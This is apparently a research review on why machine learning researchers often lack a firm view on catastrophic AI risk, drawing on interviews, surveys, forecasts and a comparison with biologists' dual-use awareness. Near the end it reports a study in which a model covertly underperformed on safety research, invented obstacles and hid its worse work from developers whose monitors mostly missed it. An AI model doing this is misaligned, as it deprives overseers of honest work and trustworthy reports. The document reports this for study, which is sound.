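Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates acknowledges that selection inflates this figure. The question became standard only in later interviews, and Gates tended to skip it with people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated. Counting everyone who didn't answer as a "no" lowers the share to 25%.

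Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new at work. People who had reported a change of mind during the interview were more likely to report a lasting effect, with a correlation of 0.49 among the 50 people who answered both questions. This suggests that the changes of mind reported in the interviews were real, though people who said yes to please a friendly interviewer might have done so both times.

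A lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean more concern. Among people who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some in the second group may have since accepted the argument, and others may have become surer of their objections, but the follow-up question didn't distinguish between these effects.

People's stated interest in alignment research was a poor predictor of what they later reported doing. None of the 13 people who had expressed some interest reported doing anything new at work. All 12 who did report something new had either said they wouldn't work on alignment or given no answer. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to measure engagement by what people do rather than what they say they might do.

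Gates had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many researchers would have changed their views over those months anyway. Gates also compares the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects openness. A researcher who spends an hour with a friendly, well-informed colleague who takes their objections seriously may change their mind even if the arguments are ordinary.

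### Tools or agents?

The nine statements in Field's survey came from the main objections that an AI model extracted from 42 of Gates's transcripts. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) took part. For six of the statements, the table gives the share who agreed and each group's average rating from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
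|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
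| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Field describes two worldviews behind these answers. In the "tool" view, AI is software like any other, people can switch it off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. People who lean toward this view also want AGI sooner and know less of the safety literature. In the "agent" view, advanced AI is more like a new species than a tool and will develop drives of its own, which researchers ought to worry about.

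The two views are clusters of statements, so they don't show how many people hold each view. Field grouped answers that tended to go together, linking two if their correlation was at least 0.25. That is a low threshold, and many respondents must have held parts of both views. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two answers are compatible, but the overlap means someone who agrees with one statement from the "tool" cluster may well reject the rest.

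### Does unfamiliarity explain the lack of concern?

The simplest explanation for why researchers hold no firm view is that they have never encountered the arguments. Field similarly suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with it. In the survey, 33% of respondents had at most heard of the AI alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence.

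Field reports the result for instrumental convergence inconsistently, giving 21% in the abstract as the share who "had heard of" it and in the results as the share who knew it well or fairly well. The second version fits the other figures, because 63% had at most heard the term, so the remaining 37% must have known at least a little about it. The share who had heard of it was therefore at least 37%, and probably a good deal higher.

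Not knowing the specialist terms is also fairly normal in a large field. In the same survey, 43% of respondents had either never heard of empirical risk minimisation or had only heard of it. This is a basic idea in machine learning theory, the principle of choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on its training data. Many of these respondents presumably train models this way every week. Similarly, 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation, so at least 14% of respondents expected such drives while knowing next to nothing about "instrumental convergence".

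Awareness of alignment has probably grown. In early 2022, 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of it. In Field's later survey, 70% of the academics, excluding safety researchers, knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The samples differ, and people interested in safety were perhaps more likely to answer Field, but sampling alone can't easily explain a gap this large. If unfamiliarity was the main obstacle in 2022, it should be a smaller one now.

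The evidence that unfamiliarity with the arguments causes low concern is weak. Field found that people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference looks larger for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with that term, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

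Safety researchers may explain part of that gap. They made up about 9% of the sample, know the vocabulary from their work, and strongly disagreed with the off-switch statement. Suppose 25 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, four of them agreed with the off-switch statement, and eight of the others were safety researchers. Without those eight, 4 of 17 (24%) would agree, which alone would reduce the gap from 26 percentage points to 17.

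The direction of cause is also unclear, as it was in AI Impacts' survey, because worry may have led people to read about the subject. Field acknowledges that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, which could strengthen or weaken the correlation.

Gates explained the arguments to everyone interviewed, so the interviews also help test whether unfamiliarity is the main obstacle. If it were, people hearing the alignment argument for the first time might find it about as convincing as people who already knew it, and they roughly did. About 53% of those who had never heard of alignment called the argument valid, compared with about 64% of those who had, a difference Gates describes as weak but fairly robust. So many researchers who had no view were willing to accept the argument once somebody had made it. But close to half of the newcomers did not accept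 it, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

A researcher's subfield may influence both familiarity with AI safety and concern about AI risk. Computer vision researchers were the least likely to have heard of AI safety and tended to reject both arguments. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to earn rewards, were more likely to have heard of it and more often accepted the alignment argument. This may be because they were better informed, or because they had spent years watching programs exploit badly chosen rewards. Gates also found that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the arguments (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.37), but nobody has separated the effect of knowing the arguments from the effect of having colleagues who discuss them.

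Researchers discuss AI risk more in some workplaces than in others. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research and so speeds up its own development. Twenty named this among the most severe and urgent AI risks. All the participants at leading AI companies reported regular internal discussions of it, while academics had often given it little thought. One doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers "even think about this problem".

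The 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about researchers in general, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some because they had published on self-improving AI and others through personal connections. The contrast between companies and universities is more useful, but it also leaves the direction of cause unclear. Company staff hear the arguments at work, which may persuade them, but participants also said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join these companies.

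### Five minutes of reading, or an hour of talk?

Field tested whether unfamiliarity causes unconcern by giving the arguments to randomly chosen respondents and measuring whether their concern increased. Each respondent rated the nine statements, read one of four short passages, and then rated the statements again. One passage was by Stuart Russell on alignment. Another, by the technologist Bill Joy, warned mostly about technologies other than AI. A third came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid AI progress. The fourth, a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, avoided AGI and existential risk and served as a baseline.

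Readers became very slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant, and the four passages had similar effects. Field suggests that people hold coherent worldviews and may be defensive about them. One respondent complained that the passage offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected that its predictions simply extended a line on a graph.

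The sample may have been too small to show a useful effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If people's answers before and after reading correlate at about 0.7, an exercise of this size could reliably detect a difference between two passages only if it were at least about 0.8 points on the five-point scale. That is almost half the gap between academics and safety researchers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, and few people would expect five minutes of reading to have so large an effect. The result is evidence against the idea that researchers need only see the arguments once, but they might still respond to a longer or better introduction.

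The choice of texts could matter too. Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot in which 28 conference authors rated introductions to AI safety. The raters preferred technical material written for machine learning researchers, usually by other machine learning researchers. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling* reports recurring complaints that texts were too philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fears and existential risk, and lacked empirical evidence. Russell's was the best received of Field's passages, which fits this pattern.

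Longer encounters have produced larger reported effects. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

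Probably few of these people were machine learning researchers. They had chosen to attend and had just listened to one of the study's two authors for an hour, and the study had no comparison group. But one result bears on the unfamiliarity explanation. Before the event, people who knew little about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who knew a lot, and only afterwards were the newcomers more worried. Their confidence in their estimates also rose, by 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. An hour with a good speaker can make people feel sure of a view they can't yet defend against a well-prepared opponent.

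Arkose, a nonprofit that has since closed for lack of funding, took the one-to-one approach further. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff held calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals, averaging 37 minutes each. They explained the risks and suggested research close to what each person already did. About half the participants gave feedback right after the call, and 78% of those said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. If nobody else benefited, that is about 41% of all participants. Only 2.3% of the people Arkose contacted responded, so the participants were unusually willing to listen.

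The studies differ in too many ways to establish that conversation influences researchers and reading doesn't. Conversation may have an advantage, because a researcher who thinks testing will catch the problem can say so and hear an answer, while a passage may never mention testing. But Field compared people's ratings before and after reading, while Gates asked people whether the interview had affected them. A researcher could truthfully answer "yes" to Gates's question and still give the same rating as before on Field's scale. A fair test would randomly assign researchers to an hour's conversation about catastrophic risk or about something else, then ask both groups the same questions six months later.

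### Assuming that things will go well

Rob Bensinger, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks instead that most machine learning researchers do little about the risk because they assume that things go well by default and that nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence to the contrary. He thinks few of them have a confident theory that AGI is safe or far away. He was struck that about half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while the field's public discussion showed far less alarm than that.

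Bensinger describes several habits of mind that could keep the assumption in place. One is confusing a cautious prediction with a cautious decision. A company planning a toll bridge may cautiously assume half the expected traffic when it estimates revenue, but its engineers should assume ten times the expected traffic when they decide how strong to make the bridge. A researcher who cautiously predicts that AI will have modest effects may mistake that prediction for a cautious basis for decisions. People also wait for a clear alarm, and their apparent calm reassures others who are waiting. They treat future AI as more of what they already know, and think about extinction in the abstract way they think about myths.

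This account would explain why knowing the arguments makes so little difference. A researcher could know them well, find nothing wrong with them, and still carry on as before. Several of the replies Gates heard fit this account, particularly that developers will solve the problem in the normal course of their work and that other people are dealing with it. The demand to see examples in current systems before taking an interest also fits.

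Other evidence fits Bensinger's account less well. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 22% of Gates's interviewees said that AI able to replace all human jobs would never come. These sound like the definite beliefs that Bensinger thinks are uncommon, unless people only come up with them when asked. The gap between survey answers and public alarm is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the answers may have been guesses. One reply to Bensinger was that most researchers have no probability of extinction in mind, because they distrust abstract arguments that lack direct evidence.

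Interviewers could test Bensinger's account by following up the usual replies. If a researcher says that developers will solve the problem, the interviewer could ask which method they have in mind and what result would make them doubt it. If most researchers can't name a method, and give the same reassurance however the interviewer changes the scenario, they are probably relying on a default assumption. If they name a method and change their answer when the interviewer rules it out, they have a view about AI. Interviewers could also ask half of a sample what evidence would convince them that an advanced system was dangerous, and the other half what would convince them that it was safe. If Bensinger is right, researchers should demand far more evidence of danger than of safety.

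## Could having no firm view be reasonable?

Holding no firm view may be reasonable, although explanations such as unfamiliarity, or a default assumption that things will go well, treat it as a fault in someone's thinking. A cardiologist has probably never worked out what she thinks about supervolcanoes, and nobody thinks that needs explaining. Machine learning researchers are much closer to AI than cardiologists are to volcanoes, but they could still give four respectable reasons for leaving the question open: the evidence may be too thin to support a probability estimate, other people may be better placed to answer, forming a view may take time and change nothing, and harms that are already visible may deserve their attention more.

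### Too little evidence for a number

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes three ways a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. The second is to calculate from a reliable model. Astronomers combine these two methods for asteroids, extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to large ones that nobody has seen. The third is to rely on personal judgement and ask people to trust it.

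Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these methods works for estimating the probability of human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these cases help little in judging whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Personal judgements vary enormously. In the 2022 forecasting study, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%.

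Track records don't show which forecasters to trust. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that reliably identifying the better forecaster from their scores would take at least a hundred million forecasts.

This is a good argument against treating 5% as a measurement. But Narayanan and Kapoor direct it at public policy, where governments owe people reasons, and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. It is also an argument against having a number, and people can have a view without one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves refuse to give a probability but have a detailed position on the risk.

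### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt it are separate steps, and each has its own limits on speed. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's harms, like its benefits, will come mainly from its use, which companies and regulators can test, monitor and restrict.

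"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help settle the question. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The paper also doubts the well-known story in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to do so. It argues that a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would fail at minor jobs, and that its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with important ones.

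Much depends on whether good behaviour in minor jobs predicts good behaviour in important ones. A system might behave well only until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem and say AI can help detect it. They also expect market pressure and regulation to reward caution, citing self-driving cars, where Waymo had both a strong safety record and commercial success. They concede that this hasn't worked for social media, where it is hard to prove what caused a harm. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies.

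A researcher who has read "AI as Normal Technology" and agrees with it has a firm view on catastrophic risk. O'Donovan and colleagues think researchers tend to see AI as normal technology, since researchers mostly worry about how people will use it. That is a reasonable reading of the survey, but someone can worry about misinformation without having worked out why a paperclip-maximizing AI would fail in the marketplace.

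### Closest to the technology, and least certain

Researchers may also be unsure because they know the technology well. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) describes how uncertainty about a technology varies with people's distance from it. The people who build a technology know its weak points and are often less certain about it than people one step removed, such as the managers and officials who rely on it. People far from the technology are often uncertain too, so a graph of uncertainty against distance dips in the middle, which gives the trough its name.

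O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support this pattern for AI. But they compared researchers mainly with the general public, and a proper test would need a group in the middle, such as investors or civil servants who work with AI companies. Who counts as closest is also debatable. An academic who classifies medical images may never have trained a large language model, and could be one step removed from the systems that worry people. In that case, the trough would predict that the academic is too confident.

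People who are uncertain in the way MacKenzie describes have reasons for it. An engineer who distrusts a missile's stated accuracy can usually say which component or test is the problem. If the certainty trough explained why researchers hold no firm view on catastrophe, they should be able to say what makes them unsure, and that would be a firm view about the evidence. Some surely can, but others in Gates's interviews seemed to be working out their answers for the first time.

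### Leaving the question to specialists

Nobody can study everything, so scientists routinely rely on each other's results. A structural engineer takes the earthquake hazard at a building site from seismologists rather than working it out alone. This is reasonable if the question belongs to a speciality, the specialists are competent, and they agree well enough for an outsider to use their answer. But the engineer still ends up with a view on earthquakes, which she takes from the seismologists and uses to design the building.

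There is no such agreement about catastrophic AI risk. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked 11 people sceptical of the risk and 11 concerned about it to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The concerned group were all experts, recruited through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

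At the start of the debate, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Even some of that change had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public began taking the danger more seriously after GPT-4 came out.

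Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the cause of the gap. Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain most of it either. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether testers would find AI systems able to operate on their own and avoid being switched off. The institute calculated that learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

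The deeper differences were about how the world works. The sceptics thought it usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans arrived. The groups were much closer on the probability of a wider range of severe harms over a thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The headline question counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so it excluded a future in which people lived comfortably but had permanently lost control to machines.

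The 22 people in the project were chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common each view is. Few of the sceptics were machine learning researchers. But the project does show that people can know the arguments for concern thoroughly and still hold a firm sceptical view. It also suggests that a researcher waiting for the specialists to agree could wait a very long time.

Leaving the question to specialists can also become circular. Governments and journalists often treat machine learning researchers as the specialists and survey them for that reason. If those researchers are relying on a small group of safety researchers, the surveys mostly record second-hand opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people already worried about AI are more likely to take up forecasting, and they describe the AI safety community as a rather insular echo chamber. If they are right, a researcher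 who defers to either group may be adopting a worry that has little basis in evidence.

### Would a view change anything?

Economists use the term "rational ignorance" for choosing not to learn something because learning it would take more effort than the knowledge is worth. A voter whose ballot almost certainly won't decide the election has little practical reason to study the candidates. A researcher could similarly argue that forming a view on catastrophic AI risk would take weeks and wouldn't change their work.

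The value of information is how much it can be expected to improve a person's decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher would need 40 hours to form a view. She thinks there is a 10% chance that doing so would convince her to change her work. If convinced, she would have a 20% chance of being able to change it, because her funder and her manager also have a say. The change would do as much good as 1,000 hours of her present work. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 20 hours of that work. This is less than the 40 hours she would need to form a view, so she should spend them on her present work instead.

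| Scenario | Chance of being convinced | Chance of then acting | Value of acting | Expected gain | Worth 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10% | 20% | 1,000 hours | 20 hours | No |
| She chooses her own projects | 10% | 50% | 1,000 hours | 50 hours | Yes |
| Acting does ten times as much good | 10% | 20% | 10,000 hours | 200 hours | Yes |
| She could never act | 10% | 0% | Any | 0 hours | No |

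The bottom row covers people for whom a view "would change nothing". The argument holds for them however great the danger, but there are very few of them. Even an engineer who can't choose her projects may review papers, advise students, answer surveys and one day change jobs. With the other numbers fixed, studying the question is worthwhile once her chance of acting on her conclusion exceeds 40%.

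Changing the assumed value of acting reverses the result most easily, because that value could plausibly be ten or a hundred times larger or smaller. That value depends on how big the risk is and how much one person can reduce it. So a researcher can't be confident that a view would be useless to her without already having a rough view.

She also doesn't have to commit to all 40 hours at the start. In Gates's follow-up, about 15% of people said the interview had led them to do something new at work, compared with the 2% chance of being convinced and acting in the invented example. If each new activity was worth only ten hours, the average gain from an hour of conversation was about an hour and a half. The true effect may be smaller, but a first look takes only an hour and would help her decide whether to spend the other 39.

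The adversarial collaboration supports the argument better, since dozens of hours of work changed the participants' estimates so little. But the participants started with firm views. Someone without a firm view has more to learn, as the newcomers at Kestin and Soares's event suggest.

### Harms that people can already see

*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* argues that focusing on existential risk distracts from harms observable today. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly want researchers and policymakers to work on risks that already clearly concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy matter far more than a machine takeover.

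The argument holds only if attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other, as it often does for an individual. A researcher who spends her week testing whether a hiring system discriminates has less time to read about loss of control, and she may be doing more good where she is. But the argument doesn't apply to someone who works on neither, and people who would prefer not to think about the subject can misuse it.

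Visible harms and catastrophic risks often call for the same measures. Narayanan and Kapoor list several that would help whichever view of AI is right, including legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report accidents. Other measures reduce one risk but increase another. Releasing powerful models openly would prevent a few companies from controlling the technology, but would make a dangerous system harder to contain. A researcher who has to advise on open release can't avoid the question of catastrophe by focusing on visible harms, because either recommendation depends partly on the answer.

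Researchers who put visible harms first are also setting priorities, and to do that sensibly they need at least a rough idea of what they are ranking lower. A researcher who has never looked into catastrophic risk may do the same work as one who thinks the chance is small and other people can do more about it, but only the second holds a firm view.

### Does uncertainty make a risk safe to ignore?

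Suppose a researcher can't decide whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.01%, 1% or 10%, and treats the three as equally likely. The average is about 3.7%, and nearly all of it comes from the 10%. Her uncertainty doesn't bring the average close to zero. For that, she would need an argument about AI that rules out the 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the average of three guesses is still a guess. But they still want governments to act on the risk, by making it a goal in itself to reduce the uncertainty and by preparing for shocks that nobody can predict. Astronomers likewise kept measuring the asteroid YR4 because it had a 2% chance of impact. Many sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were worried even by their own low estimates.

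Uncertainty doesn't justify drastic action either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies could make matters worse, because a single flaw could then affect everyone who relied on the same model. A researcher who is unsure about the risk can oppose such restrictions and still think the subject is worth an afternoon of study.

### Is AGI still far away?

One of the most common reasons for setting the matter aside is that AGI is too distant to worry about, and 42% of Field's respondents agreed with this. Recent progress has weakened the argument. In a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median estimate from over 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which a foundation offered $1 million each, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one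 of the seven, with a computer-checked proof. AI had already settled the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question in algebra. Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026) describes reactions to that result.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Mathematics was an extreme case of the general underestimation. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The score was 94% by September.

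There are two reasons not to read too much into this. First, Todd points out that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor's account would predict. Second, the boldest forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate later revised to about 75%.

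The same group has since moved closer to its original dates. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR's plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and the forecasters warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

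Other informed people expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI improving itself beyond every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The gap between 2027 and 2040, and the size of the AI Futures Project's shift in three months, both support the argument that such forecasts rest on thin evidence. But even 2040 is well within the working life of today's doctoral students. A researcher can still believe AGI is a century away, but now needs a reason to think both estimates are badly wrong.

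None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely, because mathematical results are evidence about whether AI could undermine human control, not whether it would tend to. That evidence is also indirect, since a computer can check a proof but not a plan for evading engineers. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who said, "We still haven't solved math," and added that the company's model wasn't building new branches of the subject.

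This evidence weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's position less than it weakens the belief that AGI is distant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities advance rapidly. That seems a fair response to the mathematics. But they also wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself, which looks doubtful if METR's estimate is roughly right. They could still reply that faster research inside a company doesn't remove the obstacles outside it.

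### Are there examples in current systems?

Some of Gates's interviewees wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems before taking an interest. OpenAI published a relevant example in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had seen the model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, and didn't disclose that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

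This result is far from a catastrophe, and nothing in it suggests that the model was trying to gain power or escape control. OpenAI associated the gap of six percentage points with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. The company thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases.

It does bear on whether AI systems tend to act against their developers' intentions, and whether developers would notice. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which grew during training for reasons the company couldn't fully identify. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that, as they would expect with a normal technology, people still found the problem before it did serious harm. A more worried researcher could reply that companies increasingly use AI for safety research, and that a more capable model might hide poor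 work better. Both arguments would concern a current system, so a lack of examples is no longer a good reason to stay out of the debate.

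## Were biologists and chemists more aware of how their work could be misused?

Most of the biologists who have taken part in studies seem to have given little thought to how other people could misuse their work, despite having the kind of examples of danger that some AI researchers are still waiting for. Several governments ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and in 2001 somebody sent anthrax through the American post. Chemists have had such examples for more than a century, but the evidence about their awareness is very thin. The Trench's *Promoting chemical knowledge* dates modern chemical warfare to 22 April 1915, in Belgium, and Matoušek's *The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Role of Engineers and Scientists* points out that famous chemists invented the weapons and directly developed their first mass use.

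### Twenty-five seminars

Dual-use research is done for good ends, but someone could also use its results to do serious harm. Between October 2004 and May 2005, Malcolm Dando, who studied disarmament at the University of Bradford, and Brian Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, held seminars about it at 25 universities, all but one in the UK. Most were part of the weekly seminar series that life science departments already ran. Audiences were usually fewer than forty people and always included staff and postgraduates who did practical research. Times Higher Education's *Science blasé on terror* (2005) put total attendance at more than 600.

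In *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences*, Dando and Rappert (2005) explain that they didn't use a questionnaire because their earlier interviews had found little awareness of the subject, so people might misunderstand or dismiss written questions. They also worried that scientists would feel threatened and become defensive. Instead, they held seminars where they showed slides about contested experiments, asked whether the work should have been done and published, and tried to let everyone speak before moving on. They recorded the discussions, and each analysed the transcripts separately. Their published analysis covers 17 of the seminars, and they found the later ones broadly consistent with it.

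Every seminar discussed an Australian experiment on mousepox whose unforeseen result made specialists worry that someone could misuse similar work. Dando and Rappert were so surprised by the responses that they started asking how many people had heard of the experiment. They concluded that it would be "extremely unusual" for more than 10% of an audience to have heard of it.

This is a rough figure, and one experiment is a narrow test, since a biologist could have thought for years about biological weapons without hearing of mousepox. But other evidence also suggested low awareness. Participants almost never mentioned the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and those who did rarely understood it. Hardly anyone mentioned that many leading journals had begun to check papers for security risks. No participant clearly explained how advances in the life sciences could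 add to the danger from biological weapons, even to refute the idea.

At least some participants did care about ethics. One called value-free science a "myth" and worried that ethics lagged far behind scientific advances. But a general sense of responsibility had not led many participants to think about this particular danger.

### What the biologists argued

The subject was new to most of the participants, but they still had plenty of replies. Their main objection to reviewing experiments in advance was that someone would do the work anyway. Dando and Rappert heard this more than ten times in 15 seminars. One participant compared holding back an idea to "trying to stop the sun rising tomorrow morning". Many seemed to see themselves as minor parts of a large system they had little control over.

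Dando and Rappert had planned to show more and more worrying cases until people began to object. This didn't work, because if all research is inevitable, it makes no difference how dangerous a particular experiment is. They next challenged this view directly by pointing out that governments choose what to fund and were spending far more on likely biological weapons than on many tropical diseases. That tended to end the conversation. They did better when they waited until somebody brought up funding, and then asked how it fitted with the claim that science can't be steered.

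Participants also often replied that the danger lay elsewhere. Some thought terrorists would use cheap, simple methods instead of advanced biology, and others worried more about countries where nobody regulates research. Many also argued that controls would burden honest scientists while dangerous people evaded them. One said that only "the very sorts of people we don't need to worry about" would submit their plans to a committee.

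Some of the replies were hard to reconcile. Participants in the same seminar sometimes said both that research results would inevitably spread to everyone with the right skills and that a published paper posed little danger because other laboratories would struggle to repeat the work. Different people may have made the two claims, and a group discussion doesn't show what any one person thinks. But Dando and Rappert doubted that many participants could have given a coherent set of answers even in a detailed individual interview.

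They compared what they heard with the views of two imaginary scientists. One sees a serious threat, thinks biology could contribute to it and favours review at every level. The other sees little evidence of a threat and thinks review would only get in the way. Few members of the groups had considered the question, but the groups leaned heavily towards the second scientist's arguments, probably because these were already familiar from other disputes about regulation. A person can answer any proposed limit on research with "Somebody else will do it" without knowing what the limit is for.

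How Dando and Rappert ran the seminars also influenced the replies. They asked mainly about specific experiments and possible controls, which invites objections to controls. They wanted to raise awareness, and they challenged people's assumptions during the sessions. According to Times Higher Education, Rappert said many scientists took questions about bioterrorism as an insult. A scientist who feels accused may defend research more strongly than they would over lunch with a colleague.

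### What American biologists had done

A larger study in the United States asked biologists about their conduct as well as their opinions. In August 2007, the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) emailed 10,000 of the association's life scientists. By October, 1,570 of them (15.7%) had completed the survey and another 384 had answered part of it. The National Academies' *Approach*, a chapter on the survey's methods, warns that the size of any bias from non-response is unknown, partly because AAAS had separated names from answers to protect anonymity. The committee in charge treated the results as hypotheses for further study.

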